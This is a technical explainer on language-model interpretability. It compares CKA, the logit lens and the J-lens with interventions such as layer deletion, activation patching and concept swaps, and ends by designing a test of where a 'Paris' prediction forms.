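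Researchers tested how outliers affect three similarity measures by moving 2% of the points further and further away in two datasets, one of 1,000 random points and one of 10,000 states from an image model. CKA fell to nearly zero on both. Neighbour overlap collapsed too, because similarities based on dot products allowed a few distant points to become neighbours of many others. The triplet index stayed at about 0.94 or higher because 94% of triplets include no moved point and so cannot change.

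Because of this guarantee, the index cannot fall below 0.94 if a layer changes the states of only 2% of the prompts, even if those are the prompts whose answers the layer computes. The index also does not detect some changes of scale. For example, if four points lie at 0, 1, 100 and 102 and the last one moves to 101, every point still has the others in the same order of distance, so the triplet index remains 1. A companion measure, the Quadruplet Similarity Index, compares distances between separate pairs of points and falls to one third.

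## Do the logit lens and CKA agree about where a prediction forms?

The logit lens and CKA can give opposite results for the same two layers because the lens decodes each state with the unembedding matrix, which CKA doesn't use. In trained transformers, their results often change at similar depths, but how strongly this agreement supports a conclusion about where a prediction forms depends on what causes it.

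### Three constructed cases

The vocabulary is again "Paris", "the" and "banana", whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and there is no normalisation. Suppose that after some layer four prompts have the states (1.1, 1.0), (−1.1, 1.0), (1.1, −1.0) and (−1.1, −1.0). The table shows the results of several changes the next layer could make to all four states.

| What the next layer does | CKA between the layers | "Paris" for the state (1.1, 1.0) | Top tokens for the four prompts |
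|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | Paris, banana, Paris, banana |
| Rotates every state by 90 degrees | 1 | 6% | the, banana, the, Paris |
| Adds (0, 3) to every state | 1 | 5% | the, the, the, the |
| Adds a third coordinate of 10, −10, −10 and 10 | 0.02 | 50% | Paris, banana, Paris, banana |

CKA ignores rotations and shifts, so it stays at 1 while the lens's top token changes for three or four of the prompts. The third coordinate, by contrast, doesn't affect the logits, because its weights in the unembedding matrix are all zero, but its variance is so large that it determines nearly the whole CKA score. With RMSNorm, this large coordinate would shrink the other two and lower the probability of "Paris" to 37%, but the order of the tokens would not change.

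Each change has a counterpart in real models. Representational drift can include rotations, the later layers' constant offset is a shift, and massive activations are huge coordinates whose exact values hardly matter to the output. We therefore can't infer from the CKA between two layers whether the lens gives the same predictions at both, or infer from the lens predictions how similar the layers are.

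Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret CKA as an average over many decoding tasks. For each task, the best linear readout is fitted separately on each layer, and CKA measures how well the two readouts agree on average. CKA remains 1 after the rotation because a refitted readout works just as well as before. The logit lens, however, never refits its readout and concerns a single task, and an average over many tasks gives little information about any particular one.

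### Similarity and accuracy in a vision transformer

In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) give the most developed account of why the two tools might agree. They trained DeiT-S, a 12-layer transformer that classifies images, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. They then compared every layer with the last one in three ways. They computed CKA, they averaged the cosine similarity between each image's states at the two layers, and they measured the accuracy of the last layer's classifier when applied to the earlier state, which is the logit lens for images.

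All three rose together towards the output. If layers rotated their states, CKA could stay high while cosine similarity fell. Since the two matched, Jiang and colleagues conclude that there is little rotation between the layers, and they credit the residual connections.

They tested this on simpler nine-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. Without residual connections, a layer could have high CKA with the last layer even though the final classifier did badly on that layer's states, much as in the rotation example. With residual connections, CKA and the classifier's accuracy rose together.

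The comparison doesn't rule out the other constructed cases. The researchers subtracted each layer's average state before computing cosine similarity, so the measure could not detect a constant shift. The classifier's accuracy showed that these networks had no harmful shift, but the logit lens's strong bias in GPT-Neo suggests that language models sometimes do.

### From similarity to saturation

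To explain the pattern, Jiang and colleagues assume that a trained transformer moves its states from the first layer to the last by the shortest route, called a geodesic. They take the idea from earlier work on residual networks trained with weight decay, and it resembles nostalgebraist's argument that weight decay spreads a change evenly over many layers. For a single input, the assumption means that the state travels along a straight line in equal steps:

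$$h^{(l)} = \left(1 - \tfrac{l}{L}\right) h^{(0)} + \tfrac{l}{L}\, h^{(L)}$$

Their first theorem states that on such a path the cosine similarity to a later layer rises at every step. The published proof contains an algebraic slip, but the result is correct. If the first and last states have length 1, $c$ is the cosine between them, and the state has covered a fraction $x$ of the path, then its cosine with the last state increases at the rate

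$$\frac{(1-c^2)(1-x)}{\|h\|^3}$$

which is never negative.

The second theorem connects similarity to the classifier. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern found in image classifiers after long training. The last-layer states of each class shrink to nearly a single point, the classes spread as far apart as possible, and each class's row in the classifier points towards that class. Under neural collapse, a state that turns towards its final position also turns towards the row for the right class. If all states have the same length, the logit of that class rises by $\delta$, and with $K$ classes every other logit falls by $\delta/(K-1)$. The right class therefore gains probability at every layer and stays first once it ranks first, which would explain why saturation happens.

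The proof also assumes, though the theorem doesn't state it, that each layer's change is a move towards the right class plus a part that affects no logits. This excludes changes that favour a wrong class.

Saturation follows from the straight path alone. The final token's lead over any other token is a difference between two logits, so it changes at a constant rate along a straight line. The lead is positive at the end, so if it is also positive at some earlier layer, it is positive everywhere in between. In the three-layer example used for the logit lens, the states (0.2, 1.0), (1.1, 1.0) and (3, 1) lie on a line, and the lead of "Paris" over "the" goes from −0.8 to 0.1 to 2.0. The division in RMSNorm doesn't affect this argument.

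The assumption that states follow a straight path is easy to check, because the first layer where the final token ranks first would then always be the saturation layer. Kongmanee found a gap between these two layers in a language model that answered questions from long documents, so that model's states probably did not follow straight lines.

### Training the layers to agree

Jiang and colleagues also changed the training so that earlier layers would give better predictions. Their "aligned training" applies the final classifier at every layer and adds up the errors, with weights that increase with depth:

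$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{2l}{L(L+1)}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(W h^{(l)}, y\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy classification loss, $W$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. In a 12-layer model, the last layer gets 15% of the weight and the first gets 1%. With equal weights, the early layers improved but the last one got worse. For the vision models, training alternated between the weighted loss and the ordinary one.

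Similarity to the last layer rose, and so did the accuracy of the early layers. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary 12-layer model needed all its layers to reach its full training accuracy, while the aligned model needed about seven. On ImageNet, when the researchers let the model stop as soon as it was confident enough, the aligned model ran 1.36 times as fast as the ordinary one, but its accuracy was 77.96% instead of 80.28%. A model with a separate classifier for each layer did slightly better, at 78.32% and 1.42 times the speed. But separate classifiers would make a language model much larger, increasing GPT-2 from 117 million parameters to 542 million. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with the aligned loss, its intermediate layers predicted text better than those of a normally fine-tuned copy.

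The results show that the layer where an answer becomes readable depends on how a model was trained as well as on the difficulty of the task. On the same images, the same architecture reached its full accuracy at layer 7 or layer 12, depending on its training. The experiment doesn't show that similarity produces early predictions, because the loss trains each layer's predictions directly and similarity may rise as a side effect. When the researchers rewarded cosine similarity instead, neither similarity nor accuracy improved much.

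### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Language models meet the assumptions only loosely. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) measured the straightness of the states' paths with a score that is 1 for a perfect line and higher for paths that bend more. Training straightened the paths, lowering the average score from 6.54 to 4.25. But a score of 4.25 still means that the steps, scaled to equal length, carry the state less than a quarter as far as they would in a straight line. In most of the models the paths also grew exponentially with depth, whereas the saturation proof assumes states of equal length.

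Neural collapse cannot hold exactly in a language model. It requires $K$ class directions with the same wide angle between every pair, which takes at least $K-1$ dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions. Language also lacks the clear classes of an image dataset, because the same words can continue in many ways.

Jiang and colleagues give little direct evidence on large language models. They show saturation in two Llama 3 models given the same prompt, and a word-by-word example of one model completing "Simply put, the theory of relativity states". These results show that saturation occurs, but not that similarity between layers explains it.

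Two other studies found that similarity measures and the logit lens disagree. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, gave GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's states in the two sentences and the KL divergence between the logit lens predictions from those states. The states were furthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged in the late layers, where the predictions differed most. Swapping the late states still changed the output, so those states still carried the distinction between the two senses.

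Scott and colleagues did not use CKA, and CKA might not have shown the same convergence. Their cosine distances use uncentred states, so if late layers add the same vector to every state, all the states will look more alike. In the constructed example, adding (0, 3) raises the cosine between the first two states from −0.10 to 0.86, while CKA stays at 1. Some of the sentence pairs are also unsuitable. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the revealing word "river" comes after "bank", so a model that reads from left to right can't use it when processing "bank".

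Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, applied both tools to the same models. They compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it, on 1,000 short children's stories, and matched layers at the same relative depth. Debiased CKA was 0.9998 in the earliest layers and fell to 0.790 in the last. The gap in logit-lens accuracy did not widen with depth in the same way. Accuracy was similar in the two models' first layers and also in their last, where CKA was lowest, but at layer 1 of DistilGPT-2 it was 2.1 times as high as at layer 2 of GPT-2.

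That ratio exaggerates the early difference, since the accuracies were roughly 7% and 3.5%. Equal accuracy in the last layers doesn't mean that the models predicted the same words. Differences in story length may also have raised some of the CKA scores, because the researchers averaged each story's states over 64 to 256 tokens. GPT-2's huge state at the first position therefore counts up to four times as much in a short story as in a long one.

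### CKA applied to the lens's own directions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses CKA to compare the J-lens at different layers instead of the hidden states. The J-lens corrects each hidden state using the average effect of the later layers. At each layer $l$, it gives every vocabulary token a direction, which is the token's row in $W_U J_l$. Moving a state along the direction for "Paris" makes the model more likely to say "Paris" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions as CKA's inputs, so each entry of the Gram matrix measures how similar two tokens' directions are, such as those of "Paris" and "Lyon". A high CKA score means that two layers arrange the vocabulary similarly.

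*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which makes the same kind of comparison between different models, calls this arrangement "output-sensitivity geometry". This geometry describes how the rest of the network responds to changes in a state, while a map of hidden states describes how a layer arranges a particular set of prompts. The two can differ greatly. In the constructed case with the third coordinate, the CKA of the hidden states is 0.02, but the CKA of the token directions is 1 because the added coordinate has no effect on the output.

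Gurnee and colleagues found three blocks in the map of token directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An early block covers roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block runs from about 38% to 92% of its depth (layers 38 to 92 in their numbering), and a small late block covers the rest. They analysed only 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the edges look sharper than they are. The transitions were more gradual in some other models.

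Several statistics of the J-lens's readings changed near the same boundaries:

| Statistic | Before about 38% | Middle layers | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens finds the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis, which is high if a few tokens score far above the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top word recurs at nearby positions, compared with chance | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
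| Share of the available dimensions that the token directions use | Small | Larger | Larger still |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the middle block as the layers where the model works with concepts that persist over many words, and the late block as preparing the next token. The boundary between these two blocks is the relevant one for next-word prediction, since both CKA and the lens's accuracy change there.

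But some of that agreement comes from the method itself, because every measurement depends on the same matrix $J_l$. Near the output, $J_l$ approaches the identity. The token directions then approach the rows of the unembedding matrix, which raises their CKA with the last layer, and the lens's output approaches the model's, which raises the lens's accuracy. The lens may also cause the early block's uniformity. The token directions there lie in a small part of the available space, so a few shared directions can determine the CKA score.

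Two lenses can also give different readings when their directions for a token are similar. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the average cosine between a token's J-lens direction and its logit-lens direction rose from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely agreed on the top token.

The researchers warn that the early boundary could be an artefact, because the CKA blocks don't show whether the early layers lack readable content or have content that the J-lens fails to read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the lens's failures can tell us about a model's architecture, but they can also come from the averaging.

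### Ambiguous inputs

To check the early boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model words that were partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 each time. At every layer, they measured how far the state had moved from the pure B state towards the pure A state.

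In early layers, the state moved in proportion to the mixture, so a 30% share of country A moved it roughly 30% of the way toward A. From about 38% of the way through the model, the state stayed close to one country until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched to the other. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the states in middle layers usually lay near one of the two countries, and which one depended on the sentence.

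This is better evidence that something in the model changes near that depth, because the main measurement uses only hidden states. But the change spans multiple layers, since the range of $\alpha$ over which the state switched narrowed steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth. The test also concerns how the model interprets a word it has just received, in that word's own column, so it doesn't show where the next-word prediction forms. And when the input was a single unmixed country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers, which suggests that the early layers are partly readable.

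### From context to prediction

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, intervened in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to find the change from processing the context to forming the prediction. They used 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". In one intervention, they changed the state at the starting month by adding the average difference between the states for two months. In the other, they changed the state at the last token by adding the average difference between the states for prompts with different answers.

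Changing either the starting month or the number of months shifted the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the last token shifted it mainly in the final third. Zahedi and colleagues found a switch at a similar depth in Gemma-3-4B, where replacing the country in a prompt stopped affecting the predicted capital after layer 21 of 34. In both experiments, the switch shows when the last column no longer depends on the earlier word. The answer may form in that column at once or over several more layers.

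Haim and McNamee then tested whether inputs with similar states also lead to similar predictions, which must be true for CKA and the lens to agree. They took 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and compared tokens near the end of each. For every pair, they measured the angle and distance between the two states at each layer, and the KL divergence between the model's final predictions. The angle was unrelated to the KL divergence in early layers, but in the final third of the layers, larger angles went with larger divergences. Straight-line distance had no stable relationship with the predictions at any depth, because it also depends on the states' lengths. When they shuffled the words of each passage, the relationship with angle disappeared.

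The pattern was less abrupt when every passage ended in the same token, a full stop. Both angle and distance then became gradually more closely related to the predictions in deeper layers. Mixing different tokens can therefore hide a relationship that is already developing within each kind of token.

Interventions on direction and length gave matching results. In the last third of the layers, the researchers could change the predicted month by replacing only the direction of the last token's state. Replacing only its length had no effect at any layer. Length is expected to have no effect near the output, since all three models use RMSNorm, which removes the length of the final state before decoding.

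These results come from one arithmetic task and three models of similar size, but they suggest that a CKA map could reveal something about predictions only in the last third of the layers. Before that, a layer may rearrange its inputs thoroughly without making their arrangement resemble that of the predictions. In the last third the two arrangements are related, but CKA gives more weight to states with larger norms, and the norm had no bearing on the answer.

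## How can a claim about where a prediction forms be tested?

Suppose the logit lens first ranks "Paris" top at layer 24, and a CKA map has an edge at the same depth. Layer 24 may have computed the answer. It may also have converted an answer already present into a form the unembedding matrix can decode, or produced a word that later layers don't use. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the model's internal states and measure the effect on the output.

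### What a layer curve leaves open

A word that ranks first in one layer may not rank first in a later one. On the ten-step family stories, the correct answer often ranked first in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning but ranked below a blank line in the last layer.

A word can also stay readable without affecting the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test with short passages whose language is obvious but never named. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The model now named the language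 as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Those tasks also require information about the language, so the model apparently gets it from something other than the "Spanish" direction.

Conversely, a model can use information that the lens doesn't show as a word. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, which requires some estimate of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line in one such passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions. A lens can also show only one token at a time, so it can't show all of a word that spans several. "Photosynthesis", for example, appeared at best as "phot".

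Finally, the information may be in another column.

### Recall at the name

The choice of column matters for a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In the idealised account in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the state at "Jordan" comes to represent this particular person. The feed-forward block in that column then adds facts about him, including basketball, and an attention head later moves the relevant information to the last column. A lens curve for the last column can show "basketball" only after that move, so a reader who took the curve as a record of recall would place recall too late. A curve for the "Jordan" column might not show the word at all, because the next token there is "plays".

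Experiments support a more complicated version. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the standard picture: information about the subject gathers at the last token of the name, and attention carries the relation (here, "plays the sport of") to later positions and retrieves the answer. It adds that several mechanisms contribute to recall, with additive effects. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that the last position extracts the answer mainly by attending to the subject, though feed-forward blocks also contribute. The answer ranked much higher in what attention extracted than in the subject's state. The name's column therefore holds many facts about Jordan, and attention does more than copy a finished answer from it.

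Where recall happens also depends on the length of the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tested 100 sentences whose subject is a single token. In all the models, the token right after the subject was more important than it is with longer names. The paper suggests that a one-token name has too few positions for the facts to accumulate. "France" is a single token, and in "The capital of France is" the token right after it is also the last one. Recall and prediction may therefore happen in the same column in this prompt, even if they happen in separate columns in the prompt about Jordan.

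### What each intervention can establish

If a researcher replaces one state with its counterpart from another prompt and the model's answer changes to match that prompt's, later layers must use something in that state. What the result means depends on the second prompt. For example, Gupta and colleagues' swaps between sentiment and MMLU questions could show when the model settles on a set of possible answers, but not when it picks one. Even a successful swap doesn't show which layer computed the information.

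A failed patch is harder to interpret. If the country's name has already influenced two columns, replacing the state in one of them leaves the other intact. The patched run then contains Japan in one column and France in the next, a combination that may never have appeared in training. If the model outputs "Lyon" or nonsense, the patch may have damaged the computation without showing where the information about the country is held.

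Deleting a layer tests whether the prediction depends on what that layer adds, but redundancy can hide the dependence. Suppose "Paris" ends with a logit 4 points above that of "Lyon". Layers 18 and 21 each contribute 3 points to this lead, and the other layers together subtract 2. Deleting either layer leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same and neither layer seems necessary. Deleting both puts "Lyon" ahead by 2. Later layers may also compensate for a deletion by adding more than they normally would. Even if a deletion does a lot of damage, the prediction doesn't necessarily form in that layer, because the deletion might have removed a constant offset that all later layers rely on for every question.

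Swapping two adjacent layers tests whether their order matters. If the output barely changes, neither layer depends much on receiving the other's result first, but the model may still need both.

Early exit, which predicts a token from an intermediate layer and skips the layers above, tests whether those layers are necessary for the current token. If the exit decodes with the logit lens, its agreement with the lens is not additional evidence, because the two are the same computation. A correct exit is also little evidence that the skipped layers are unnecessary for the rest of the text, because the full model's upper layers attend to their states at this position when predicting later tokens, and an early exit never computes those states.

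### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied two of these interventions to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn, swapped each pair of adjacent layers, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones on a million tokens. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions.

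The ends of the network were more fragile. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions and left the models uncertain among many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. A year earlier, Belrose and colleagues had deleted single layers and found that only the first was crucial. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel, so the first feed-forward block depends only on the current token.

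They attribute the robustness of the middle layers to residual connections, which allow many short paths through the network to contribute to the same prediction. From these results and others, they proposed four stages:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The following layers build up features of the context, with little progress towards a prediction in the logit lens.
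3. From about the midpoint, many components together turn those features into a prediction.
4. The last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence.

The evidence for the last two stages comes partly from individual neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens appeared around the model's midpoint and were most common at about 85% of its depth. Neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered the promoting neurons in the last few layers. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the lens's distribution rose again near the end, which suggests that the last layers make an overconfident prediction less certain.

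Lad and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The stages overlap, and averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. For example, if only 5% of tokens depend on a fact that one layer recalls, deleting that layer could ruin all of those predictions and leave the other 95% unchanged.

Later tests on newer models gave less uniform results. In Garcia's tests on Qwen3-8B, deleting a single layer caused little harm for some layers and a great deal for others. Researchers have also tested particular pieces of information instead of whole layers, such as months (Haim and McNamee) and countries (Zahedi and colleagues).

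### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens directions to change one concept at a time. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. For example, when the model was about to say "Soccer", they measured how much of each state lay along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", then swapped the two amounts without changing the rest of the state. The new item, which had ranked outside the top ten, reached the top five in 88% of trials.

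They then tested whether other directions that encode the same concept would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the model's state before it replied to a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part that could be reproduced by combining 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. With edits of equal size, the first part moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials and the remainder did so in 5%, although the remainder contained about 93% of the vector's variance. When the researchers also held the concept's J-lens components at their original values, so that later layers couldn't restore them, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

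A large component of a state can therefore have little effect on an answer, which is a problem for variance-weighted measures such as CKA. But the test favours the J-lens, because the task was to output a word and the J-lens's directions are by definition those that tend to make the model output one.

Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify a spider before answering "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

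A simpler explanation would be that the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so that the edit changes the answer directly. To test this, the researchers exchanged either the intermediate word or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the edit to "spider" worked only through the overlap, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth. But exchanging the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

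Multi-step arithmetic shows the order of predictions in more detail. Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. In the J-lens, 21 reached first place at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79% and 49 only in the final layers. To check this without the lens, the researchers averaged the model's states over many prompts with the same intermediate value, took the difference between the averages for two values and added it at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer at about 71% depth and changing 42 did so at about 79%, while changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence for the order of the steps. The exact depths are less certain, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers, and 71% and 79% are two sampled layers apart.

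A further test in Sonnet 4.5 shows that later layers calculate with these values. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Edits that simply pushed the model towards saying "63" would not have produced two different correct results. Exchanging 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to use information that these directions don't capture.

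Even when the later layers use a concept, its role can depend on depth. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence that implied France, then had to name that country in one task and a different country in the other. Removing the "France" direction at layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing the direction at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Testing only the first task would have suggested that the earlier layers don't use the concept.

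### What next-word curves omit

Some layers' states are useful in ways that a next-word curve doesn't measure. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the states of each layer as text embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text, in 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. The tests covered transformers including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

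Choosing the best of several dozen layers after seeing the scores exaggerates such gains, since some layer will beat the last one by luck. But luck doesn't explain why the good layers tend to lie near the middle. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which information about meaning was not always strongest in the last layer. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in the task the model was trained for, which for most of these models is predicting the next token. A layer where the logit lens shows only noise may therefore be the best for comparing the meanings of two texts.

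Prediction curves can also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed photographs to three models that accept images and asked whether a certain object was present. They used the tuned lens to record the logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer, which gave two curves per question. A linear probe using only these curves predicted whether the photograph contained a person with 69% to 75% accuracy, although the question was about something else. With only the final logits of "yes" and "no", the accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

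The shape of a "yes" curve thus depends partly on image features unrelated to the question. If one set of photographs contains more people than another, the average curves for the two sets could differ even if the model reaches its answers in the same way. This is a reason to match prompts closely before comparing curves.

### A scoring error in DoLa

The way a study scores answers can also create an apparent effect of depth. DoLa is a decoding method that tries to make models more truthful by contrasting layers. It applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token by

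$$F(w) = \ln \frac{p^{(L)}(w)}{p^{(l)}(w)}$$

which favours tokens whose probability rises between the two layers. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in later layers, so true answers should gain the most.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports an error in the original evaluation. The test, TruthfulQA, compares complete answers of different lengths, and the original study summed $F$ over each answer's tokens as if it were a log-probability. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens cannot raise an answer's total, but the values of $F$ were positive, so each extra token did. An answer with eight tokens that score 1 each would beat one with three tokens that score 2 each, by 8 to 6. In many of the questions, the correct answer was also the longest.

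Da Silva and colleagues corrected the error by applying softmax to the scores before adding them up. One of the test's measures is the share of the total score that goes to correct answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, this share was 0.41 without DoLa. The original evaluation reported 0.64 with DoLa, and the corrected figure is 0.52, so slightly more than half of the reported gain came from the scoring error. Of the nine other models tested, only Pythia-6.9B improved substantially, and the share for Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

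The researchers also raised the scores without contrasting any layers. They shifted the final logits so that all were positive, skipped the softmax and added a constant to each one. A constant of 20 worked best. In the example above, that constant would give the longer answer another 100 points over the shorter one.

In logit-lens plots, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then began to rise sharply at the same layer, so a contrast with earlier layers could do little to separate them. Someone who plotted only the correct answer might have concluded that the model recalls the truth at that layer.

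### A test for the France prompt

Suppose a researcher claims that a 32-layer model given "The capital of France is" produces "Paris" at layer 24, at the last token position. A testable version of this claim would be that the activations at that position encode France but not Paris through layer 23, and that layer 24 adds Paris.

A single prompt can't support a general claim, so the researcher starts with all countries. Those whose capital the model gets wrong are left out, as are those whose capitals begin with the same token. The researcher also leaves out countries such as Mexico and Singapore, because the model could answer by copying part of the question. If 80 countries remain, the researcher can use 40 to choose the layer and keep the other 40 for the test. A second wording, "France has its capital in the city of", separates the country from the last token. A control prompt, "The language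 of France is", has the same country but a different answer.

The researcher then applies the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens at every layer, and compares their rankings with one based on word frequency alone. To remove the advantage of common words, the study can compare two capitals across two prompts. With $z$ for the lens's logits at layer $l$,

$$D^{(l)} = \big[z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Tokyo}}\big]_{\text{France}} - \big[z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Tokyo}}\big]_{\text{Japan}}$$

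If "Paris" leads "Tokyo" by 3 in the prompt about France and by 1 in the prompt about Japan, $D$ is 2. Any fixed bonus for "Paris" appears in both brackets and cancels, so $D$ would be 0 if the lens's output did not depend on the country. A positive $D$ could still mean only that the state contains information associated with France. The same calculation on the language prompts tests for this, because "Paris" is not the answer there. If $D$ is just as large on those prompts, the lens has not detected an answer to the question about capitals.

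For CKA, the researcher compares the last-column states of all 80 countries between layers, one wording at a time. With states of 4,096 numbers, ordinary CKA would give unrelated Gaussian layers a score of 0.98, so the study needs debiased CKA. Shuffling the countries in one of the two layers shows what scores to expect by chance, but not whether an edge in the map is real. Recomputing the map with random subsets of countries shows whether the edge stays at the same layer. An edge at layer 24 that also appears with the language prompts is probably not specific to capitals. A missing edge wouldn't refute the claim, because a small change in the states can determine the answer.

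Patching comes next. At each layer, the researcher takes the last-column state from "The capital of France is" and inserts it into "The language of Japan is". The output indicates what the state contained:

| Output | What the inserted state apparently contained |
|---|---|
| Japanese | Neither the country nor the request for a capital |
| Tokyo | The request for a capital |
| French | The country |
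| Paris | Both of these, or the finished answer |

To measure how much patching itself disrupts the model, the researcher also inserts the state from the other wording of the France prompt. The answer should remain "Paris", so any drop in its probability measures the disruption from a slightly mismatched state. The score in every test is the softmax probability of the capital's first token, so the length of a name cannot affect it.

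The output "Paris" doesn't show whether the state already contained the answer or only information that later layers combined to produce it. The researcher can adapt the spider test to distinguish these cases. At each layer of the last column, one edit exchanges "France" for "Japan" and another exchanges "Paris" for "Tokyo". The edits have to exchange amounts already in the state, because if they simply added "Tokyo", the residual stream could carry the word to the output even from a layer that contained nothing about capitals. The researcher should also repeat the test with directions computed from average differences between states, because the J-lens may not detect the capital in earlier layers.

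If the claim is right, exchanging the countries changes the answer only up to layer 23, and exchanging the capitals changes it only from layer 24 on. The claim is wrong if exchanging the capitals already works reliably at layer 20 on the 40 countries kept for the test. It would work that early in the imagined model from the first section, where attention moves the capital to the last column at layer 20 and layer 24 only makes it readable.
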